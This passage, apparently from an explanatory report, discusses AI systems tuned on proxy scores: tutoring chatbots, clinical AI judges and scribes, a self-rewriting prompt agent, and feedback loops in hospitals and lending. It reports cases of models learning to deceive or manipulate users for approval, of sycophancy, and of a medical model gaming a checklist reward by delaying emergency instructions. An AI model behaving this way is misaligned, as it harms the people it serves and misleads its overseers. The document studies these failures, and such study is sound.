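The researchers tried two remedies. They added general safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was hardly any safer. They also had another model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk people out of their trips instead.

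No real people took part, and the researchers admit that their setup for the risky decisions is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues found similar harm in Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of Llama, but newer models might behave differently. The GPT-4o episode, about five months after the paper appeared, provides some of the missing evidence, because real users' approval probably helped make a real product worse. But GPT-4o flattered people in general, and neither case shows a deployed system singling out vulnerable people, let alone children. The worry is that some children are "easily convinced" or "dependent on the chatbot".

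### Better practice, worse exams

Tutoring software can aim for an apparently safer score, the share of exercises that pupils get right. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how learning changes when AI help raises that share, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without help.

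The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. A third group used a version of GPT-4 that was given the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than answers. The table gives the average mark out of 100 for the students without AI and, for each of the other groups, that average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

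| Help during practice | Practice mark | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The hint-giving chatbot raised practice marks by 127% and had no measurable effect on exam marks.

Neither chatbot tuned itself, so the experiment is evidence only about how well practice marks work as a score. A developer who relied on practice marks would have added the plain chatbot to a textbook course and harmed the students. But practice marks would have correctly guided a choice between the two chatbots, because they ranked the hint-giving one above the plain one. The same score can therefore be a good guide for one decision and a bad one for another, and software that tunes itself to practice marks cannot detect when they are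 misleading.

Students' opinions would have been no safer to optimise. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and that those with the hint-giving one thought they had done significantly better on the exam. The most common message students sent to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but the researchers concluded that the main problem was students relying on it instead of working through the exercises.

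The study covered a single school, and the exam came straight after the practice, so the results can't show whether the loss would have lasted. A larger trial suggests that even reasonable measures of classroom work can conflict. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in a US district practised mathematics with or without AI support. Those with AI attempted fewer questions but answered more accurately. A program that tuned itself to the number of questions attempted would tend to remove the AI support, while one that tuned itself to accuracy would tend to keep it.

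### What the rules restrict

Most rules that protect children online restrict the data a company may use or the features it may offer, and few address the score a system learns from.

The COPPA rule mainly restricts data. The FTC amended it in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company now needs separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's personal information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC states that disclosure for training AI is not integral. A homework app therefore can't rely on its ordinary consent form to give another company pupils' conversations to train a model on. A company that trains its own model on its users' conversations needs only the ordinary consent, so the amendment does little to stop a large developer from tuning its product on what children type.

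Companies must also tell parents why they need to keep children's information and when they will delete it, as Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) explains. Deletion protects privacy and leaves less data for careless training, but it also leaves fewer old records for testing a new version before release.

The FTC has considered limiting what companies may use children's data for. COPPA lets a company recognise a child's device from one visit to the next without asking a parent, if it collects nothing else and uses the information only to run the service. In January 2024, the FTC proposed barring companies that rely on this exception from using the information to prompt children to use the service more. Most commenters opposed the proposal, saying it would also cover homework reminders, alerts about a child's turn in a game, and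 perhaps any design that made an app more pleasant to use. The FTC agreed that the wording was too broad and dropped it.

A group of state attorneys general made the more precise suggestion that the exception should cover choices a child makes, such as the layout of a page, but not personalisation based on what the child searches for, buys or watches. Most recommendation systems learn from that kind of data. The FTC declined, though companies still may not use the exception to build a profile of an individual child. It also said that it might take action under general consumer law against unfair practices that prolong use and put children at greater risk. Companies therefore have to guess which practices the FTC would consider unfair.

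COPPA also stops at a child's thirteenth birthday. The high-school students in the Turkish experiment would have been too old for its protection.

California came closer to restricting what a chatbot may optimise for. An early version of Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. That clause would have applied whether a designer had planned the behaviour or the chatbot had learned it from its users. Legislators seem to have dropped it before the bill passed, since a duty to notify users appears to have replaced it in a later digest of the bill published by CalMatters.

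The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243*, which became law on 13 October 2025, regulates the design of companion chatbots and what companies disclose about them. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it the first enacted law on companion chatbots with protections tailored to minors, and notes that people who suffer harm can sue.

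Later state laws restrict the product more tightly. In September 2026, California's governor signed bills that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). A session limit works like the cap on an insulin pump's adaptive rate. A company may still tune its chatbot to hold a child's attention, but the limit caps how much time it can gain. In October, New York banned certain chatbot behaviours with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

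In Europe, the guidelines on protecting minors that the European Commission published in July 2025 come closest to regulating the signals a system learns from. They advise online platforms to base what children see mainly on explicit signals, such as interests a child has selected, and less on behaviour such as viewing time. They also recommend that platforms turn off autoplay, streaks and push notifications by default. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform is meeting its legal duty to protect minors. They cover services where people share content publicly, such as social networks, so many tutoring apps fall outside them. Explicit signals can also teach a system the wrong behaviour, as when thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

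Britain's Children's Code, which the data protection regulator has applied since September 2021, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Under the code, companies should not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, and should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. Tuning a feed to each child's viewing habits depends on profiling, so the code indirectly limits that kind of optimisation.

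COPPA, Senate Bill 243, the European guidelines and the British code set no conditions for approving a new version of a model. They also treat a system that learns every night the same as one that engineers retrain every quarter. Supporters of limits on optimisation think this is the right approach, although they would want the rules to cover aims more fully.

### What children could lose

Critics of strict limits reply that adaptation is most useful for children, because they differ so much and change so fast. The best evidence for this comes from Chung and colleagues' trial of the tutoring system they built. Unlike the trials of HeartSteps and Oralytics, it randomly assigned people to live adaptation or a fixed schedule.

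Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot, which avoided giving students answers before they had made an effort. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, software picked the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

For each student, the software estimated the starting level, the highest level the student was likely to reach, and the speed of learning. After each problem it revised these estimates, using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of problems, found the one that should lead to the best performance, and gave the student the first problem in it. As with an insulin pump, people had fixed the method in advance.

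Among 770 students who had volunteered, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. That would move an average student past about 6% of the class. Chung and colleagues say this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, which seems like a lot for a change in the order of exercises. The Hechinger Report notes that students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed sequence.

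The gain seems to have come from students engaging more with the practice problems, though the evidence for this is weaker than the exam result because students were not assigned to different levels of engagement. If so, a rule against any feature that increases engagement would have blocked a tutor that helped students. A rule against tuning for engagement would have allowed it, because the software chose problems for their expected effect on performance.

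A ban on learning from young people's data would have stopped this system too. The researchers set it up with data from a pilot course the previous summer, and the software then relied on each student's own work. They obtained the participants' informed consent, which is practical for a course with about 1,000 students but harder for an app with millions.

COPPA lets an app record a child's voice without a parent's consent if the company uses the recording only to carry out the child's request and deletes it immediately afterwards. If the app often misunderstands six-year-olds, the company can't use those recordings to improve it. It has to find parents who will let it keep some.

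Distress is a more serious case. California expects companion chatbots to respond properly when someone mentions suicide, so they have to recognise what that person means. Teenagers may hint at it in slang that adults rarely use and that is out of date within a year. A detector that never learns from young people could miss these hints. This argument is based on plausibility rather than a trial, and it supports regular retraining more clearly than live self-tuning. A detector that tuned itself to the share of its alerts that staff confirmed could end up like the alert in the invented hospital, raising fewer false alarms but missing more children.

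These objections are stronger against bans on data than against limits on aims. Limits on aims are harder to enforce, though. A regulator can see autoplay or a streak counter by opening the app, but it can't see the score the system is trained to raise. A company could also replace time spent with "satisfaction" or "lessons completed" as the target and get much the same app. Schools can check more easily because they already test their pupils. A school could give half its classes a fixed version of a tutoring program and the other half the version that tunes itself, then set them all the same exam without AI. By comparing the results, it could find out whether the tuning was helping, even without knowing what the program was tuned to achieve.

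## Does the score used for tuning measure what matters?

A school's exams can show whether a tutoring program works, but they come at the end of term, and software that tunes itself needs a score much sooner. Quick scores are often slightly wrong, but this does little harm if the error is the same for every version, because the best version still gets the highest score. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* describes ten test cases in which an AI judge rated treatment plans 0.1 to 0.5 points higher than specialists did, on a scale from 1 to 3. A developer could still use that judge to compare versions if it overrated them all by the same amount.

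The error becomes a problem when it differs between versions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. The note omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, but it can still pass if the judge has no criterion for follow-up instructions.

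Suppose the scribe's current prompt leaves out this instruction in 2 of every 100 notes, and the judge gives its notes an average of 84 points. A new prompt produces shorter notes, which average 86 points but leave out the instruction in 12 of every 100. If a correct score would deduct 50 points for each missing instruction, the average should be 83 for the old prompt and 80 for the new one. The judge overrates the old prompt by one point and the new one by six, so a team that trusts the judge installs the worse prompt.

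This can happen without anyone intending it, because a note has limited room and leaving out something the judge doesn't score makes space for things that earn points. Scoring more notes doesn't help. Random errors average out over thousands of notes, but this judge fails to detect the missing instruction every time. Each further round of tuning can make the omission more common, much as users' approval helped to push GPT-4o towards flattery.

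### Scores available now, outcomes known later

In all four fields, the outcome that matters usually arrives long after the scores that could drive tuning.

| Use | What can be measured today | What matters | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: advice on diagnosis and treatment | Doctors' acceptance of the advice, experts' ratings | Whether the patient recovers without avoidable harm | Days for a transfer to intensive care, weeks for many specialist diagnoses, years for a slow-growing cancer |
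| Medicine: AI-written notes | An AI judge's score, the doctor's edits | Whether the next doctor has the facts needed | When someone needs a missing fact, if anyone traces the problem to the note |
| Lending | Approvals, early missed payments | Whether borrowers repay, and whether refused applicants would have | Months to years, and usually never for refused applicants |
| Law: research and drafting | Whether the cited cases exist, how much of the draft the lawyer keeps | Whether the advice is sound and serves the client | Months to years, or never if no court tests it |
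| Law: bail risk scores | Agreement with past decisions, recorded arrests | Whether release was safe, or detention necessary | Months for people released, never for people held until trial |
| Children: tutoring | Correct answers, minutes of use, ratings | What the child can do later without help | At the next exam, or the following school year |
| Children: child protection | Social workers' agreement with the ranking, repeat reports | Whether the child is safe | Months to years, and some harm never comes to light |

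Even careful expert ratings of an AI system's output are a proxy for its effect on care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned groups, rather than individual patients, to care with or without an AI adviser. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the adviser's outputs from its most serious alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But the trial found no clear difference between the two arms in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

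One possible reason is that clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the reviewed encounters. If that is the reason, tuning the adviser to raise the experts' ratings would have improved the part that already worked. The trial's estimates are imprecise, though, and don't rule out a useful effect on prescribing.

### An agent that rewrote its own prompt

A score can also fail because it is based on too few cases. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, an open-source program that rewrites a language model's prompt without human help. Its task was to decide whether a patient's note recorded a particular symptom. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes, one per patient, for shortness of breath (present in 23%), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" that can follow Covid (3%). Pythia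 used 200 notes to improve its prompts, and the researchers kept the other 200 for validation.

The first prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, one agent classified the notes and Pythia compared the results with the clinicians' labels. If the prompt missed too many cases, a second agent explained each miss, and a third used the explanations to rewrite the prompt. Two other agents did the same for false alarms. If a rewrite lowered the F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, Pythia went back to the previous prompt.

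For brain fog, the prompts swung between finding every case in the validation notes and finding none. Sensitivity was zero in the third and sixth rounds, while accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%.

The arithmetic is simple. Three per cent of 200 notes is six cases, which leaves 194 notes without brain fog. A prompt that finds none of the six and raises four false alarms makes ten errors, so it is right on 190 notes, or 95%. The F1 score is

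2 × cases found ÷ (2 × cases found + false alarms + missed cases),

so it drops to zero when a prompt finds no cases. The table compares that prompt with three others. The third row is invented, and the last is a list of medical terms that Cagan and colleagues used for comparison, which flagged every note.

| Classifier | Cases found (of 6) | False alarms (of 194) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
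| Answers "no" every time | 0 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Prompt with 95% accuracy and no cases found | 0 | 4 | 95% | 0 |
| Invented useful prompt | 6 | 20 | 90% | 0.375 |
| List of medical terms | 6 | 194 | 3% | 0.058 |

Anyone who chose by accuracy would prefer the two useless classifiers in the first rows to the one that finds every patient.

Pythia had targets for both sensitivity and specificity, rather than accuracy, but its results still swung because each of the six cases changed sensitivity by 17 percentage points. A rewrite that removed false alarms could exclude all six cases, and the next rewrite, meant to recover them, could let in too many false alarms. By the seventh round, F1 on the validation notes had dropped from 0.25 to 0.09 for brain fog, from 0.72 to 0.60 for chest pain and from 0.75 to 0.41 for shortness of breath.

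The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that redirected Pythia whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this produced the best F1 score on the tuning notes, 0.47, but a score of zero on the validation notes. The guiding agent gave Pythia more ways to fit the wording of a handful of positive notes, and that wording didn't carry over to new patients. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's summary for general readers, says the guiding agent made the swings worse. The paper itself reports smaller swings on the tuning notes and more overfitting, meaning that Pythia fit those notes more closely but failed on others.

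The second remedy was a selector agent, which let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 score on the tuning notes. This avoided the collapse, but the selector picked the first-round prompt for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds of self-improvement contributed nothing to the final result. For brain fog, it also missed a better prompt from the second round, which would have scored 0.44 on the validation notes instead of 0.25.

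Cagan and colleagues tested one language model on three symptoms at one institution, so their results can't show how common such swings are. They say the instability grew as symptoms became rarer, but shortness of breath, the most common of the three, lost more of its F1 score than chest pain did. The number of notes a hospital needs to label is more certain. Measuring a sensitivity of around 75% to within ten percentage points takes about 72 true cases, which at 3% prevalence means labelling about 2,400 notes.

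### AI judges and the errors they pass

Clinicians can label the right answers for symptom detection in advance, but a consultation note or a reply to a patient can be good or bad in many ways, so someone has to read it. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one company's scribe drafts notes for more than a million encounters a week. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that expert assessment cost $5 to $10 per answer in recent tests. At that price, checking all those notes would cost at least $5 million a week, which explains the appeal of AI judges.

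Developers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a constructed example to show why that figure can mislead. A judge and a group of clinicians each label 100 notes as safe or unsafe. They agree on 90 notes, but the judge passes five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If only five are unsafe, it has caught none, even though its agreement with the clinicians is still 90%.

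Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, distinguishes the two sets of notes. It is 0.80 for the first and about −0.05 for the second. A hospital still needs the counts of missed errors, because a judge that passed every note in the second set would reach 95% agreement.

Real AI judges have made errors this large. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of an AI adviser for children's medicine in which AI judges agreed with physicians when both rated safety on a graded scale. When asked for a simple pass or fail, however, the judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several models agreed with the physicians no better than the best single judge did, and the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. A second judge therefore adds less protection than a fully independent one would.

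AI judges are particularly weak at noticing missing information. In another study that the perspective cites, eight designs of AI judge could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve this. They got better at detecting omissions only when they checked every fact in the transcript against the note, and even then the improvement was partial. Tuning on a judge's score is therefore likely to leave errors like the missing chest-pain instruction in place or make them more common.

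A score also depends heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through commercial AI scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the notes. They then had one model judge the same 1,295 suspected errors under two different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. For the same notes, the share with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

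Fox and colleagues say neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 suspected errors that a strict panel of AI models had rated important but rejected. They considered all 13 genuine, so the strict panel's count is probably too low.

The lenient instruction also changed which errors counted, which matters more for tuning than a proportional rise in every count. The strict panel confirmed 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient judge confirmed 88.5%. Moving text to the right heading would therefore gain many points for a scribe tuned on the lenient judge, but almost none for one tuned on the strict panel. Whoever writes the judge's instructions decides, perhaps without realising it, what the scribe will improve.

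Choosing between versions of a text is harder for a judge than spotting mistakes. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* found that replacing experts with AI judges changed the preferred text in 41.7% of paired comparisons, compared with about half if the choices had been made by coin toss. The AI judges missed only about a tenth of clinical errors, so one could be of some use to a hospital as an extra check, even if it was a poor way to pick the next prompt.

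An AI judge's errors can also change when the system it scores changes. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found in *Who Judges the Judge?* that AI judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended partly on which model had written the answers. A judge that clinicians validated on last year's version of a scribe may be less reliable on the retrained version.

### A safer score and fewer correct diagnoses

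A judge's scores can measure a change correctly and still favor a harmful update. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt meant to stop medical models from giving firm answers on thin evidence. The prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and lacked, decide whether it had enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis if it didn't. Four models each answered the same 300 questions with this prompt and with an ordinary one.

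The share of answers that the main judge rated as unsafely overconfident fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. With a judge from a different developer, the improvement was 13.1 percentage points, about half as much. Doctors who reviewed a sample found that the main judge flagged all six answers they considered unsafe, but also nearly half of the safe ones.

The models did become more cautious. To test whether the judge was merely rewarding the prompt's headings, Afrasyab kept the headings but told the models to commit to an answer. The overconfidence rate rose to about 80%, so the headings alone didn't earn a good score.

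But the score treated a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the model had enough information, so a model that refused to answer anything would have scored even better. In cases with enough information, correct diagnoses dropped from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was two percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 75% to 17%. Software that picked prompts by the overconfidence score alone would have installed the new prompt for both models.

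Those losses are provisional, because a single AI judge decided which diagnoses were correct and no clinician checked its decisions. Afrasyab's warning about judges, if right, applies to this result too. Still, a fall of 58 points is so large that the judge could have made many errors and there would still be a real loss.

Training a model on the score, rather than only using the score to choose a prompt, gives the model many more chances to exploit what the score omits. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model whose reward was its total points on a checklist. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. In another study, judges with a checklist preferred the trained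 model, while judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness. Neither study measured harm to patients.

### Evidence from outside the judge

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that AI judges can still suggest changes but should never supply the only evidence for them. Once a team keeps whichever version scores higher, the judge has become part of the intervention being tested, whether software makes the switch or a person approves it.

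In this procedure, the team first freezes the judge's model, instructions and criteria, and compares its verdicts with those of several clinicians working independently. The judge can then help find a promising new version of the system. Before the team decides whether to release it, reviewers who did not help build the judge or choose the new version compare it with the current one. They don't know which version wrote each answer or how the judge rated it. The cases come from a set kept sealed during development, and the team sets the pass mark beforehand.

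The sealed set loses its value once the team uses its results to guide revisions. After release, clinicians also read a random sample of the outputs that the judge passed, because the judge can't refer failures it doesn't detect. If clinical performance falls short, the team rolls back the update even if the judge's scores have improved.

Clinicians are unreliable judges too. In a study of 124 urology consultations that the perspective cites, three specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. But clinicians' errors do less damage than the judge's because the new version wasn't selected to benefit from them. Suppose reviewers compare the two scribe prompts on 300 consultations, and the old prompt leaves out the emergency instruction about six times and the new one about 36 times. Reviewers who overlooked a third of the omissions would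 still count about four and 24, and would reject the new prompt.

The cost depends on how often the system changes. At $5 to $10 per answer, reviewing both versions on 300 cases would cost $3,000 to $6,000, which a hospital group or a vendor could pay every quarter. For a scribe that updated every night, the same test would cost about $1.1 million to $2.2 million a year and require 300 new cases a day. The remedy therefore suits planned releases much better than online self-tuning, unless the updates are so small and reversible that they need less evidence. Abou Mrad and colleagues accept that the evidence should grow with the possible harm, the number of patients affected and how hard the change is to undo.

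The perspective notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for AI judges, and that the agency's 2026 discussion paper on generative devices doesn't specify what evidence is needed for a change that a judge selected. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no expert check of the judge. The perspective's own proposed requirements are untested, and one of its writers co-founded a company that builds oversight for clinical AI.

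### Where tuning on a score has helped

Some scores leave little room for this kind of failure because they don't depend on a judge's opinion. A program can check the arithmetic in a dose calculation or confirm that an order has reached the patient's record. An insulin pump's glucose readings are similarly direct. But tuning on direct checks works only if they cover the whole task, because a correctly calculated dose of the wrong drug still passes an arithmetic test.

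Judges can also improve when clinicians spell out what they want. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge with explicit criteria agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to patients' questions about surgery. Its kappa was 0.852, so the agreement wasn't just because one verdict was far more common than the other. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge that graded medical answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 points to 0.94 when developers added examples marked by clinicians, and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines. It also caught some clinical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. In this case people tuned the judge towards clinicians' ratings, which is much safer than tuning a medical system towards an unchecked judge.

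The group behind the brain-fog experiment had better results with an earlier loop of the same kind, which refined its own prompts to find signs of memory and thinking problems in patients' notes. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* reports the result under the heading "Autonomous Optimization Works". According to HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026), the researchers tuned that version on a balanced set of notes, then tested it on a separate set in which the condition was as common as in real life. A balanced set has plenty of positive cases, so a single note can't change the score as much as it did for brain fog. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of notes per patient, but adding positive cases to the tuning set is an easy precaution.

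Several teams have improved clinical models' benchmark results by training them on judges' scores, and in two reports clinicians who didn't know which model they were rating confirmed gains. These results are evidence that a judge's score can lead to better answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues found that none of these studies compared judge-made with clinician-made training labels in a prospective test using independent clinical measures. They suggest training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and requiring that any shortfall in the judge-trained model's performance stay within a margin that clinicians have justified in advance.

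## Do a system's own decisions distort the data it learns from?

Even if a team measures exactly the outcome that matters, such as whether a patient deteriorated, it can learn the wrong thing because the system may already have changed that outcome. Last year's hospital records describe patients the software had flagged for extra care. A lender's records show repayment only for the people it lent to. A system that learns from data its own outputs have altered is in a feedback loop.

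### A successful alert that retraining switches off

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive at a hospital with a particular combination of low blood pressure and rapid pulse, and 300 of them deteriorate under usual care. A model trained on records from before the hospital used alerts therefore estimates each patient's risk at 30%. The software alerts a nurse whenever the risk is at least 25%, so these patients are treated early. Early treatment prevents two-thirds of the deteriorations, and only 100 patients deteriorate in the first year.

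The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, in which these patients have a risk of 10%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop and 300 patients deteriorate in the second year. Retraining on the second year's records raises the estimated risk back to 30%, and the alerts resume.

| Model in use | Estimated risk | Alerts | Patients who deteriorate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
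| Original | 30% | On | 100 |
| After the first retraining | 10% | Off | 300 |
| After the second retraining | 30% | On | 100 |

If the hospital continues this way, an average of 200 patients deteriorate each year, twice as many as if it had kept the original model. Each version is accurate for the year it was trained on, and a test on records withheld from that year would confirm this. But the nurse needs to know what would happen without an alert, and the first year's records don't show this. Adding the new records to the old ones doesn't help much. If the original records also covered 1,000 such patients, the combined risk is 20% after the first year and 23% after the second, so the alerts stay off for two consecutive years.

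Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They warned that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such a loop self-negating, because people act on the prediction and prevent the outcome. In a self-fulfilling loop, their actions cause the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive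 it and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts the chance of survival for similar patients at 0%, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them.

### The loans nobody made

Lenders have a different problem, because they never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A hypothetical lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $2,700 on a default, so it approves people with at least a 90% chance of repaying. It has lent to only 20 self-employed people, and three defaulted. Its model therefore puts self-employed applicants' chance of repaying at 85% and rejects them all. In fact, 92% would repay, and at that rate three or more of 20 borrowers would default about one time in five by chance.

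The next year, 1,000 self-employed people apply. The lender rejects them all and retrains its model on the same 20 records, so the estimate stays at 85% however often it retrains. Mistakes against whole groups can therefore last indefinitely, even though this one costs the lender $60,000 a year in lost profit. If the lender expects 95% of another group to repay and only 85% do, it makes 1,000 loans, sees about 150 defaults and lowers its estimate, so mistakes in an applicant's favour get corrected.

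A lender's decisions can also affect whether approved borrowers default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to someone it considers risky. The higher payments make default more likely, and if the borrower defaults, the bank's records seem to justify the rate.

Police and social workers also find more crime and abuse where they look for it. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) cites a mathematical model of policing in which officers go where they have found crime before. If the model counts only the crimes officers discover, a slight difference between two districts eventually sends all the officers to one of them. A child-protection agency that retrained its system on confirmed abuse could concentrate its visits in the same way, because its staff can confirm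 abuse only in families they visit.

This distortion can happen without AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulation to examine how studies of diagnosed patients shape doctors' idea of a disease. Doctors may then miss patients who don't fit that idea, which keeps those patients out of the next study. Software that tunes itself could speed up this loop.

### Simulations, and a little evidence from real hospitals

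Adam and colleagues simulated a self-fulfilling loop with real records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever their model wrongly predicted a death, they assumed the doctor believed the prediction and gave only palliative care, and they changed the record from survival to death. With the original records, a model updated every year ranked patients by risk of death much better than one trained on the earliest two years and never updated, but with the altered records the updated model did worse.

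AUROC may not reveal this damage, just as it may not reveal a loss of calibration. In one test, it stayed steady while the model wrongly predicted death for a growing share of survivors. That share grew more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and real doctors would probably not abandon treatment because of one prediction.

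In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how well a predictive model appears to perform when the treatment works. The model never changed, but its measured performance fell as its alerts led to more treatment. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted those figures might retrain or scrap a good model.

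Good accuracy after release can be just as misleading. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones. The patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment and die sooner, so the model separates the two groups even better than before. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, using the model has not changed those outcomes.

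This complicates the evidence that fixed models go out of date. Kopanitsa followed a patient deterioration model in routine use and found that its predictions became increasingly extreme. The same pattern would also be expected if staff were successfully treating the patients it rated as high-risk. Kopanitsa found a link with missing data, and both explanations could be partly right. A hospital that simply retrained the model would be assuming that treatment had made no difference.

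There is less evidence from real care. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to test how well age and haemoglobin level each predicted death within 24 hours. Age did far better than haemoglobin, which was no better than chance. Low haemoglobin can be a sign of severe bleeding, which doctors can treat, and the researchers argue that successful treatment hides the danger in the records. A model trained on those records might learn to pick out old patients rather than those whom prompt treatment could save. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of treatment, and nobody retrained a deployed model.

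The strength of the loop also depends on whether alerts help patients, which hospitals can't assume. In two randomised trials cited by Logan Ellis and colleagues, alerts for sudden kidney injury changed what doctors did but didn't improve patients' outcomes. In one, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without. Treatment that doesn't work leaves the recorded risk unchanged, so a retrained model would keep sending the alerts. If treatment harmed patients, the retrained model would predict an even higher risk for similar patients.

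According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, many studies of deployed models compare results before and after the launch, and only a handful of trials randomly assign hospitals or wards. A before-and-after study can't easily separate the effect of a model from the effects of other changes in care. The simulations show that a feedback loop can make retraining harmful, but a hospital can't use them to measure how strong its own loop is.

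### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Machine learning normally assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, *D*. Because performative predictions make the data depend on which model is in use, they write the distribution as *D*(*θ*), where *θ* is the model's parameters. In each round of retraining, engineers choose the parameters that minimize average error on data produced under the previous model. A model is stable if retraining on data produced under it gives the same model.

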